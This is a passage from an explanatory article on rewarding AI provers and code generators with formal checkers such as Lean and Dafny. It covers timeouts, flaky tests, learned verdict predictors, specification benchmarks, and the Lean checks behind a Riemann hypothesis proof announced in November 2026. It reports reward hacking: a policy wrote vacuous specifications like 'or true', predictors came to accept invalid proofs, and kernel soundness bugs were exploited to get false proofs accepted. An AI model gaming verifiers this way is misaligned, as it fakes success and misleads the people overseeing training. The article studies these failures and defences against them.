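A lower time limit seems to be the easiest remedy, and it worked well in the table above because the slow program was wrong, but slow proofs are often right. Milikic and colleagues sampled 24,576 rollouts from their prover, and 870 hit the 60-second limit. When they checked those again with a limit of 600 seconds, 797 finished and 463 of them (58%) were valid. Among the rollouts that had received a verdict the first time, 64% were valid, so a timeout was very weak evidence that a proof was wrong.

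The team then trained the same prover with different time limits. Lowering the limit from 60 to 13 seconds reduced the checking time from 420 seconds to about 90. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems that the prover solved after one pass through the training problems. The last row shows a run in which another model predicted some of Lean's verdicts.

| Training reward | Time per step | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts |
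|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60 s limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13 s limit | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and predicted verdicts | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |

With one attempt per problem, the prover trained with the shorter limit scored 2.6 points lower, a difference of nearly a third of the gain from training with the longer limit. Each Lean-only result comes from a single training run, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The two provers also trained on the same number of problems, not for the same amount of time. In the time the 60-second run needed, the 13-second run could have completed 46% more steps, which might have made up some of the difference.

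The loss is plausible given how GRPO treats a failure. If three of eight proofs are correct but one of those three times out, that proof gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1.29, so training makes it less likely. If it were the only correct proof in its group, the group would produce no update.

Milikic and colleagues' settings also include a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout. GRPO can magnify this small penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven proofs in a group are wrong and score 0, and the eighth times out and scores −0.02, the standard GRPO formula gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong proof +0.38. More than half the timeouts that the team could recheck were valid proofs, so the penalty could push the policy away from the only correct proof in a group.

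In a programming contest, the time limit is part of the task, so a program that is too slow is wrong, but a valid proof is valid however long it takes to check. When a developer limits checking time to save money, only proofs that are both valid and quick to check earn the reward. The policy can then learn to avoid powerful but slow tactics, even for theorems that need them.

### Busy machines and flaky tests

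The time a check takes also depends on what else the machine is doing. Xin and colleagues sent their 5,000 proofs to AXLE on the eight-core machine, first eight at a time and then 16 at a time. Throughput stayed at 2.09 proofs per second, but the median time rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. The verdicts didn't change, because the limit was 150 seconds and only five proofs reached it. With a six-second limit, about a tenth of the proofs would have timed out when eight ran at once. More would have timed out with 16, when a tenth took over 11 seconds.

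The same proof can therefore pass on a lightly loaded machine and fail on a busy one. These failures are likely to cluster when a batch of rollouts finishes together, because that is when a training service is busiest.

One solution is to limit the work a check does instead of the time it takes. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports that the library's maintainers mostly measure performance by counting processor instructions, because clock times vary with how the operating system schedules processes. Lean can also limit a proof by "heartbeats", which count memory allocations. Milikic and colleagues set a limit of 800,000 heartbeats when they labelled proofs for their benchmark. A developer still needs a limit in seconds for a process that has stopped responding, but it can be long enough that ordinary load doesn't change the result.

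Zarov and colleagues set time limits on their agents, but a crowded cluster makes every agent slower. They therefore calculate how long each rollout would have taken on a fixed reference system and apply the limit to that figure, so an agent doesn't lose working time when other jobs are using the machines.

Tests of code can also be flaky, meaning that the same program passes on some runs and fails on others. A test may depend on the date, on a network connection, or on which of two parallel operations finishes first. If a suite has 20 such tests and each fails 2% of the time on correct code, a correct program passes all of them only 67% of the time. Random false negatives like these mostly slow learning, according to the theory and experiments of Rad and colleagues, but the errors aren't random if only some kinds of solution trigger them.

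Developers can look for flaky tests before training by running the tests on the gold patch repeatedly and discarding any that ever fail. This takes many runs, because 20 runs would still miss about 36% of the tests that fail 5% of the time.

Rerunning failed checks during training lets through more correct work, but also more wrong work. Suppose a test suite fails correct programs 5% of the time, and a program with a timing bug passes it 10% of the time. With up to three tries, a correct program almost always passes, and the faulty one passes 27% of the time. Retrying is safer when the failure came from the machine rather than the test. AXLE, for instance, automatically retries a request after a crashed worker or a network error.

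When a check returns no verdict, the software can drop the rollout, which avoids the false zeros that Zarov and colleagues warned about. But if it dropped every rollout that timed out, training would not discourage endless loops, so the software needs to record the cause of each failure.

### Predicting Lean's verdict

To speed up checking, Milikic and colleagues trained two models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. The first estimates whether the proof is valid. If it predicts that the proof is valid, the second copies it out, adding the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The software accepts the proof if no error appears. On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the two models together agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. They processed about 3.5 proofs per second on one GPU, compared with 0.8 for 64 Lean processes.

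During training, Lean and the two models start on each batch together, with the models running on otherwise idle GPUs. The models finish after about 90 seconds on average. By then Lean has returned 43% of its verdicts, and the software uses the models' predictions for most of the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. This shortened training steps by 31%, and the prover trained this way solved almost as many problems with one attempt as the prover trained with Lean and a 60-second limit. A second run with predicted verdicts gave similar results.

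The predictions also allow some valid proofs to earn a reward when Lean times out. The two models accepted 80% of the 463 valid proofs that Lean hadn't finished checking within 60 seconds. This may partly explain why this prover did better with 32 attempts than either of the provers trained only on Lean's results.

However, the predicted part of the reward is a learned judgement, so it has the weakness that led DeepSeek-AI to avoid learned reward models. The two models wrongly accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25, 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. When the team used only the first model for the predictions, the rate reached 74.1% by step 250, and with a much smaller model it reached 99.6%. The errors increased even though Lean checked 43% of the proofs. The pair's error rate rose more slowly after step 125, but it kept rising, so the results don't show that the method is safe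 for a much longer run.

Training the predictors took 740 GPU-hours, not counting the collection of 4.84 million labelled programs. The method saves 330 seconds on eight GPUs per step, or about 0.73 GPU-hours, so a team that trained its own predictors would need about 1,000 steps to save as much GPU time as the training used. The EPFL team has released its models, so others can skip this training if their proofs and Lean version are similar enough.

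Groups with more processors have less reason to accept predicted verdicts. Milikic and colleagues note that Kimina-Prover's developers reported using 640 cores for checking, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's developers reported thousands. They expect their method to help less at that scale because checking may no longer delay training.

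## Programs with proofs: rewarding code that meets a formal specification

A test suite checks a program on the inputs somebody chose, whereas a proof can cover every input. To reward a policy for proofs about programs, a developer needs a specification (a precise description of what the program must do) and a tool that checks whether the program meets it. The specification usually has a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.

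Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, lets programmers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. Verus does the same for Rust programs, and Nagini for Python programs. These tools pass most of the proving to an automatic solver. In Lean, the programmer or the model writes the proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

### Specifying a sorting function

This Dafny function is supposed to sort a list of whole numbers:

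```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires that, for any two positions in the output, the earlier number is no larger than the later one. The function ignores its input and always returns an empty list, which has no two positions to compare, so Dafny accepts it. A policy rewarded whenever Dafny accepts its code would receive full reward for this function.

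A second postcondition excludes this function:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how many times each number occurs. For the input 3, 1, the empty list now fails because both numbers are missing. A postcondition that compared only which numbers occur would let a function turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. With both postconditions, each input has exactly one correct output, so any function that Dafny accepts sorts correctly, whatever algorithm it uses.

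Suppose the policy now writes an insertion sort, which takes the numbers from `a` one at a time and puts each in its place in `b`. The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass individually. The policy has to add loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass. The invariants here are that `b` is in order and that it contains exactly the first `i` numbers of `a`.

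Dafny turns the program and its annotations into proof obligations. The invariants must hold before the first pass, when `b` is empty and `i` is 0. Each pass must preserve them, and when the loop ends they must imply both postconditions. Dafny also checks that the loop ends and that the program never reads past the end of a list. Dafny translates the obligations into an intermediate language called Boogie and passes them to a solver such as Z3 (Yan, Che and colleagues, *Re:Form*, 2025).

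If the policy leaves out the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it sorts correctly. The reward therefore depends on how well the policy writes both programs and proofs.

### Re:Form and the empty specification

Yan and colleagues trained a policy to write the specifications. It received a Dafny program without specifications and had to return the same program with preconditions, postconditions and invariants added.

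Public Dafny code is scarce, and only about 1,200 programs remained after cleaning. The team therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python programs into Dafny and annotate them, allowing up to ten rounds of repair to get each one accepted by Dafny. In a trial, this worked for 55 of 100 programs. The collection contained about 20,000 programs, none with handwritten specifications. The team used 3,000 for supervised training, 4,500 for reinforcement learning and 512 for evaluation. It trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with four rollouts per program.

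The first version of the reward gave credit for code that compiled and for a specification that Dafny could prove. The policy learned to drop clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that were true of any program. One specification included the condition that 500 is at most 5,000. Another added "or true" to a condition, so the condition could never fail.

The team then added a "subset reward", which compares the policy's specification with a reference specification that Claude wrote. The policy earns this reward only if its precondition allows every input that the reference allows. For those inputs, every output that satisfies the policy's postcondition must also satisfy the reference's postcondition. Dafny checks both conditions.

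Suppose the reference for the sorting function has both postconditions and the policy writes only that the output is in order. For the input 3, 1, the empty list satisfies the policy's version but not the reference, so the policy doesn't get the subset reward. The promise about 500 and 5,000 fails in the same way. The check on preconditions stops a policy from requiring a list of negative length, which would make any postcondition true because no such list exists. That requirement fails the check because the reference allows ordinary lists.

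The table shows results on the 512 evaluation programs for the smallest and largest models, with one attempt at each program.

| Model | Training | Accepted by Dafny | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | First reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | With subset reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B | Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | First reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
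| 14B | With subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the first reward, the smallest model's programs passed Dafny's verifier as often as the largest model's, and a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have kept the wrong reward. Yan and colleagues report that the share of strong specifications kept falling during training with this reward. The final figures were still slightly above those for supervised training alone, so the main loss was the improvement the models could have made.

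The gains were small on harder programs. On 300 programs that chain several functions together, reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's acceptance rate from 8.3% to 14.0% and its share of strong specifications from 4.7% to 7.7%.

The subset reward is only as demanding as Claude's reference. If the reference requires only that the output be sorted, a policy that writes the same requirement earns the full reward. The policy sometimes wrote a stronger specification than the reference. For a program that finds a marked square in a grid, the reference assumed that the square exists, while the policy's specification also covered grids without one.

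A specification written from code may also describe the code's mistakes. Yan and colleagues tried their model on six short programs with bugs or hidden assumptions. In three cases, Dafny rejected the program because the model had stated what the function was evidently meant to do, for instance that an absolute value is never negative. Such a rejection is useful to a programmer, but in training a rejected specification earns no verification reward.

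For a function that divides 100 by x, the model required x to be nonzero and to divide 100 exactly. The second condition needlessly excludes inputs such as 3, for which whole-number division works, though Yan and colleagues present the requirements as revealing a hidden assumption. Dafny accepted the condition because a guarantee that covers fewer inputs is easier to prove.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

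The training system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids weak specifications by giving the policy a specification it may not change. The policy writes the program and its annotations over as many as 20 turns, receiving the verifier's error messages along the way. The largest policy had 35 billion parameters.

The reward for a failed attempt depends on how many of the task's obligations it meets. The software groups obligations by type and takes a weighted average of the share met in each group. Suppose a task has two postconditions, with a weight of 1 for that group, and two safety obligations, such as keeping list accesses in range, with a weight of 0.5. A program that fails only one postcondition scores

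(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67

A complete proof scores 1 plus a bonus of 2. The task sets the number of obligations, so a policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. A program with an altered specification scores at most 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, so a model scores higher by giving up than by assuming what it should prove.

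Partial credit has the same weakness here as it had with tests. The function that returns an empty list meets one of the two sorting postconditions. Dafny can prove neither for a correct insertion sort without invariants, because it cannot infer anything about the list after the loop. If only postconditions counted, the function that returns an empty list would score 0.5 and the correct program would score 0.

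Ma and colleagues partly remedy this by first training a "proof specialist", a second model that only writes missing annotations, and then no longer updating it. Whenever the policy submits a program, the specialist replaces its annotations, and the policy receives the higher of the scores for the original and re-annotated versions. If the specialist found the right invariants for the insertion sort, that program would score 3. The specialist raised the final success rate on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, from 88.7% to 93.5%.

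The table compares rewards for the largest policy on DafnyBench programs outside the training set.

| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward for obligations met | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the pass/fail reward's lower scores to groups in which every attempt failed. But the policy's initial success rate was about the same on both tasks, so a general shortage of successes can't explain why the graded reward helped so much more with code generation. Code generation may have had more problems on which every attempt failed. Ma and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its score on the test programs, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores.

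Training on Dafny carried over to Verus to some extent. On a set of Rust tasks, the policy's success rate at writing code with proofs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

Ma and colleagues also had the policy repair real Python projects. It wrote a patch and, separately, a verified Nagini program that modelled the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the Nagini program, so hidden tests still graded the patch. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% with the specialist and from 62.4% to 68.8% without it, though the run without it showed no clear upward trend during training.

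### From mathematics to finding bugs

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that a prover trained mainly for mathematics also found bugs in ordinary software. In Mistral's test, the tool Aeneas translated Rust code into Lean. Leanstral then inferred the programmers' intent from the code and stated it as properties to prove. It tried up to four times to prove each property and, if those attempts failed, up to four times to prove its negation.

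The company reports that the process flagged 47 violated properties in 57 repositories. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. One function added 1 to its input while decoding a number, which caused an overflow when the input was the largest 64-bit value, a case testers could easily miss.

The other 36 flags, more than three quarters of the total, did not point to genuine bugs. If Lean had accepted a proof that the property was false in each case, then the translated code did violate it. Probably either the programmers never intended the property or the translation changed the program.

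It is also unclear how much of this ability came from training on mathematics. Leanstral's training included an environment where it edited files and completed proofs in Lean repositories, and Mistral reports no comparison with a model trained without the mathematics.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, mostly about compilers, programming languages and other software. Another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, does well on miniF2F's competition problems but proved only 5.6% of these theorems, even when given the relevant definitions. Proofs in Mathlib use widely shared definitions, while each software project defines its own terms across many files.

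### Current benchmarks of verified code

VeriSoftBench supplies the theorem, and the model writes only the proof. In its developers' tests, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 41.0%, with the definitions and lemmas needed for the human proof already selected. With the wider repository as context, the score was 34.8%. On an easier subset of 100 tasks, Gemini scored 65% and Harmonic's prover Aristotle scored 69%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) claims 94% on 100 tasks for the company's prover, Aleph, which can't be compared with the 41.0% on the full set.

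*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 short Lean tasks that can test how well a system writes code, specifications and proofs, separately or in combination. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but it proved only 4.9% with one attempt per task.

Companies have since claimed perfect or nearly perfect scores on Verina. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 96.8% for Aristotle. Logical Intelligence reports 100% for Aleph and says Verina's developers confirmed the result. Both systems are provers, so these scores are probably for the version in which Verina supplies the code and the specification. Harmonic also shows Aristotle disproving a claim with a counterexample, which means the code or the specification was wrong. If any Verina task was false as stated, a system could score 100% only if the task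 was corrected or a disproof earned credit.

When a model writes the specification, Verina compares it with a reference specification that people have checked. For a function that removes the item at position k from a list of five, counting from 0, the precondition k < 4 is too strict because it excludes the last item, and k < 6 is too loose because it allows position 5, which doesn't exist. Verina's software first tries to prove that the two specifications agree, and uses test cases when it can't.

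CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, requires the specification, the code and the proofs. The first entry on Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* solved one problem, but it used Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, supplies the same specifications for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, which allows a fair comparison between the three.

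The table gives the highest score from these sources for each benchmark. The DafnyBench figure covers only the programs that Ma and colleagues kept for testing.

| Benchmark | Specification | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | Supplied | 97.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Ma and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, 500 tasks | Supplied | 41.0%, Gemini 3 Pro | Xin, Chen and colleagues |
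| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Supplied | 94%, Aleph | Logical Intelligence, company claim |
| Verina | Supplied or written, by task | 100%, Aleph | Logical Intelligence, company claim |
| CLEVER | Written by the system | 1 of 161, Claude 3.7 | Trishul Lab |

### Proofs and tests compared

The main advantage of a proof over tests is that it covers every input the specification allows, including cases nobody thought of in advance. For example, a program meant to find the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers in a list might wrongly print 0 when every number is negative. Tests catch this error only if one of them uses such a list. A specification could require that the result is the total of some non-empty run and that no run has a larger total. No valid proof exists that the program meets this specification, because 0 is not the total of any run of negative numbers.

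But a proof covers only what the specification states. A function that tries every possible arrangement of the list would satisfy the two sorting postconditions, but it would take years on a few dozen numbers and fail a contest's time limit. A specification can cover speed, but that takes extra work. Leanstral used 2.7 million tokens to prove that insertion and deletion in a type of search tree are fast, working with code that counts its own steps.

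Tests are also far easier to obtain than formal specifications. Developers write them in their ordinary work, which is how the Qwen team could make so many repair tasks from pull requests. SWE-Proof, the set of Python repairs that Ma and colleagues used, has only 500 tasks. A model can produce more specifications by translation, as one did for Re:Form, but the reward then depends on a model's interpretation of what the program should do.

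Automatic solvers such as Z3 add false negatives because they can fail to prove true claims, and Ye, Yan and colleagues note that solvers often give little indication of why a proof failed. These failures are also systematic, so a policy rewarded through Dafny may shift toward simple, slow algorithms because their invariants are easier to find. Lean shows each step, so a model can find where its proof went wrong, but the model has to write much more of the proof itself.

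Some properties are hard to put into a specification. A programmer can specify that a button appears on the screen, but not that people will understand what it does. When software uses an outside service, a proof about it may also depend on assumptions about that service. For example, a shop's program might be proved never to charge a customer twice, assuming that the payment service ignores repeated requests with the same number. If the service stops ignoring them, a repeated request will charge the customer twice, even though the proof is still valid. A test against the real service could reveal the change.

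### The work of writing specifications

Logical Intelligence, which has a commercial interest in verification, argues that it will become a core requirement as AI writes more software, and that the current alternative of generating more answers and adding models to criticize them won't scale indefinitely. The sorting example is a better argument, because its two-line specification describes the result completely and remains valid if someone replaces the algorithm. Once a person has checked those two lines, a verifier can judge any number of programs against them, and nobody has to read the programs to know that they sort correctly.

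The usual reply is that someone still has to write the two lines and notice when the second is missing. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs, or more than four hours each. Real software needs longer specifications. The median specification in SWE-Proof has 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. A reviewer can more easily overlook a missing condition in a specification that long.

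Models can draft specifications, but judging the drafts takes more work. Re:Form and Verina both need a reference to compare drafts against, and most of the violations Leanstral flagged were not bugs. Verification therefore saves the most labour when the requirement is short and stable but the program is long or changes often, as with sorting, data formats and encryption.

It saves much less when people haven't decided what they want. Before anyone could write a specification for the Qwen team's "do-while loop" issue, someone who knew the project would have to decide whether the bitwise operations belonged in it.

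## What a passed Lean check certifies: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the full argument only in Lean. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the argument fills 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, more than anyone could read.

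A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint declaration of "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it.

Although the proof is a research result and not part of a training run, a prover in training is rewarded on the same basis, that Lean accepts its proof of a given statement. Experts spent days establishing what Lean's acceptance showed in this case, whereas a training run may rely on such acceptance millions of times with much less scrutiny.

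The checks completed by late November had found no errors. Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one. The institute's rules normally require publication in a recognized journal and then a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had made no decision about the prize.

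### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

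Whether the code compiles is the easiest thing to test, but some claimed proofs fail even that test. In January, when Buzzard and Kontorovich (2026) discussed a supposed solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems, Buzzard recalled that its author had offered Lean code that didn't compile.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the result matched the original proof file byte for byte, across more than 61.5 billion bytes. The match rules out a file that looks different on the author's machine, but answering the other three questions requires other checks.

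### From source text to proof term

Lean processes a proof in two stages. Elaboration runs the tactics and translates the source text into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a minimal formal language. The kernel then checks that term against the rules of Lean's logic.

This theorem says that if p and q are both true, then so are q and p:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
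  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `h` is the assumption that both are true. The `constructor` tactic splits the goal in two, and the next lines prove each half from `h`. Elaboration turns these three steps into a proof term whose main part is

```lean
And.intro h.right h.left
```

In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. The term takes the pair `h` and builds a new one in the opposite order. The kernel computes the new pair's type, `q ∧ p`, and compares it with the statement. If a faulty tactic had left the pair in its original order, the type would have been `p ∧ q` and the kernel would have rejected the proof. *microlean macrolean*, which describes two ways of running such checks, explains the general principle that proving a theorem means constructing a function with a particular type.

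The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own tactics. The kernel is small because it only has to check finished terms. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a natural fit for AI, since the kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how. A language model can guess at every step, and a bug in a tactic such as `omega` can waste time, but neither should cause Lean to accept a false theorem if the kernel is sound.

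### Axioms and unfinished proofs

Lean's kernel checks that a conclusion follows from the rules of the logic and any axioms the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as one.

A Lean file can also declare new axioms. If a file declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

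A more common problem is the placeholder `sorry`, which people use to leave a proof unfinished while they work on something else:

```lean
theorem smaller (n : Nat) : n + 1 < n := by sorry
```

The theorem is false for every n, but Lean gives only a warning. A reward function that checked only for error messages would give this file full reward.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and any use of `sorry` appears there as an extra axiom. This list can be used to directly test Alpöge's statement that he and Claude formalized the arguments "without assumptions". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

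### False proofs that Lean accepted

The list of axioms is useful only if the kernel works correctly, and several faults in it became known in 2026. On 22 July, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file, and a malicious program could use this fault to make the kernel accept any theorem. According to Lean's release notes, a program running in the same process as the kernel already had cruder ways to do this. Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be fraudulent, was not vulnerable.

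A more serious case followed days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry` but relied on a gap in how the kernel checked certain definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers submitted a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

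This time, Comparator was vulnerable too, and so was nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Kumar's proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Another fault affected several versions of the official kernel between 4.28.0 and 4.33.0. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the official kernel accepted the faulty definitions even when it rechecked them from exported data, while kernels that independently worked out the same rules rejected those definitions.

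A bug outside the kernel can also make the Lean editor accept a false proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few meaningless lines that the editor marked as a checked proof of that theorem. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. These cases do not suggest that ordinary proofs are often wrong, because each false proof needed an odd construction that mathematicians would be unlikely to write by accident. The danger is greater when the proof's author is looking for a way to pass the check.

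### How much several kernels add

A second kernel helps because two teams working separately seldom make the same mistake. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit a kernel for testing on a public site, and the developers investigate disagreements.

For Alpöge's proof, the checkers first converted the compiled code into an export file containing only definitions, statements and proof terms. The kernels read this file as data and ran nothing from it, so a malicious program in the source files couldn't interfere at this stage.

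Sutherland reported that nanoda accepted the whole export in 27 minutes 42 seconds, using 80 threads, and that another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computing steps. The official kernel had accepted every module separately. It was still rechecking the full export on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

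Kumar's proof is a reason not to rely only on the number of kernels that accept a proof, because an author who knows of a different bug in each of two kernels can fool both at once. Two of the checkers, con-leche and the related con-ron, protect against this better than adding more checkers would, because they come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had begun similar work by proving parts of its own kernel correct, and found one soundness bug in the process. These formal proofs still assume that the compiler and the computer running the checker work correctly, but an exploit would now have to defeat those as well as several unrelated programs.

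Some people still expect a false Lean proof to be accepted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes its writer's wager that one will survive review by both people and AI within a year. Kumar's false proof did not survive review, because anyone who read it could see the trick. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read that way, so the case for it depends mainly on the checkers. That case is strong, and Sutherland has put the chance of something strange in the proof at approximately zero.

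### Checking that the proof matches the statement

A kernel confirms that the theorems in a file have valid proofs, but a file may contain thousands of theorems, and the one with the right name may not be the statement the reader expects. A dishonest author could weaken the statement, or leave its text unchanged and redefine one of its symbols earlier in the file.

In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked for a tool to close this gap by comparing a proof with a reference statement and a list of permitted axioms. The tool could reject some valid proofs if necessary, but it should never accept an invalid one, and any failure should be treated as urgently as a kernel bug.

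Comparator, from the Lean FRO, now does this job. SafeVerify, a similar tool, takes two compiled files, one with the reference statements and one with the submitted proofs, and checks that the second proves the theorems in the first. PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used SafeVerify for some entries on its leaderboard.

Money gives people a reason to cheat, as Hernández and Rute (2025) discussed in December. Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system built on verified Lean proofs, members of the community immediately thought of ways to cheat it. A training reward creates a similar incentive to cheat.

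### What a quick training check leaves out

For each of Buzzard's questions, the table compares the answer for Alpöge's proof with what a fast reward function might do. Some training systems do more than this.

| Question | Alpöge's proof | A fast reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement? | Experts compared it with Mathlib's definition | Uses the statement in the dataset |
| Compiles? | Dozens of separate builds | One build, often in a process that stays open |
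| Proves that statement? | Two independent comparison tools | May look only for the theorem's name or text |
| Exploits a fault? | Several kernels, an inert export, a list of axioms | Usually one kernel, sometimes no list of axioms |

The open process deserves the most attention because any program in the policy's file runs there alongside the kernel, which Lean's developers call unsafe. A server can reduce the risk by allowing only ordinary tactics in the policy's answer and giving each request a fresh process, as AXLE does.

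If a policy finds a way to exploit a kernel fault once in a million attempts, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with more than five million attempts, would reward the exploit about five times. The same exploit would work on every other theorem, so the policy could learn to use it generally, as the arithmetic models did with the word "python".

People found the two July faults with help from AI models, and I know of no reason to think that provers in training routinely find them. But a prover doesn't need a kernel bug to get an invalid proof accepted if the software around the kernel has a gap, as the early Lean REPL did.

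A developer could export the proofs that pass and send them to an independent kernel. The time Nanoda took to check Alpöge's proof suggests that checking proof terms needn't be slow, and failed attempts need no second check. If rechecking every pass takes too much compute, the developer could start with proofs that were the only success in their group of attempts, since a proof that half the group found is less likely to depend on an obscure fault in the first checker.

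### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

None of these tools can tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers had the benefit of a definition that already existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. In substance, it is:

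```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here s is a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. Under the definition, the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it a value with no mathematical meaning.

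Someone who knows the subject can check those lines in minutes. `riemannZeta` is harder to check because its definition depends on many others. One way to test definitions is to see whether known results follow from them. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in evenly spaced sequences, and that proof would probably have failed if the functions had been defined incorrectly. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's proof gives other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

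The certificate covers only five named theorems, including a generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider class of functions, but the checks do not cover that extension.

### Assumptions that cannot all be true

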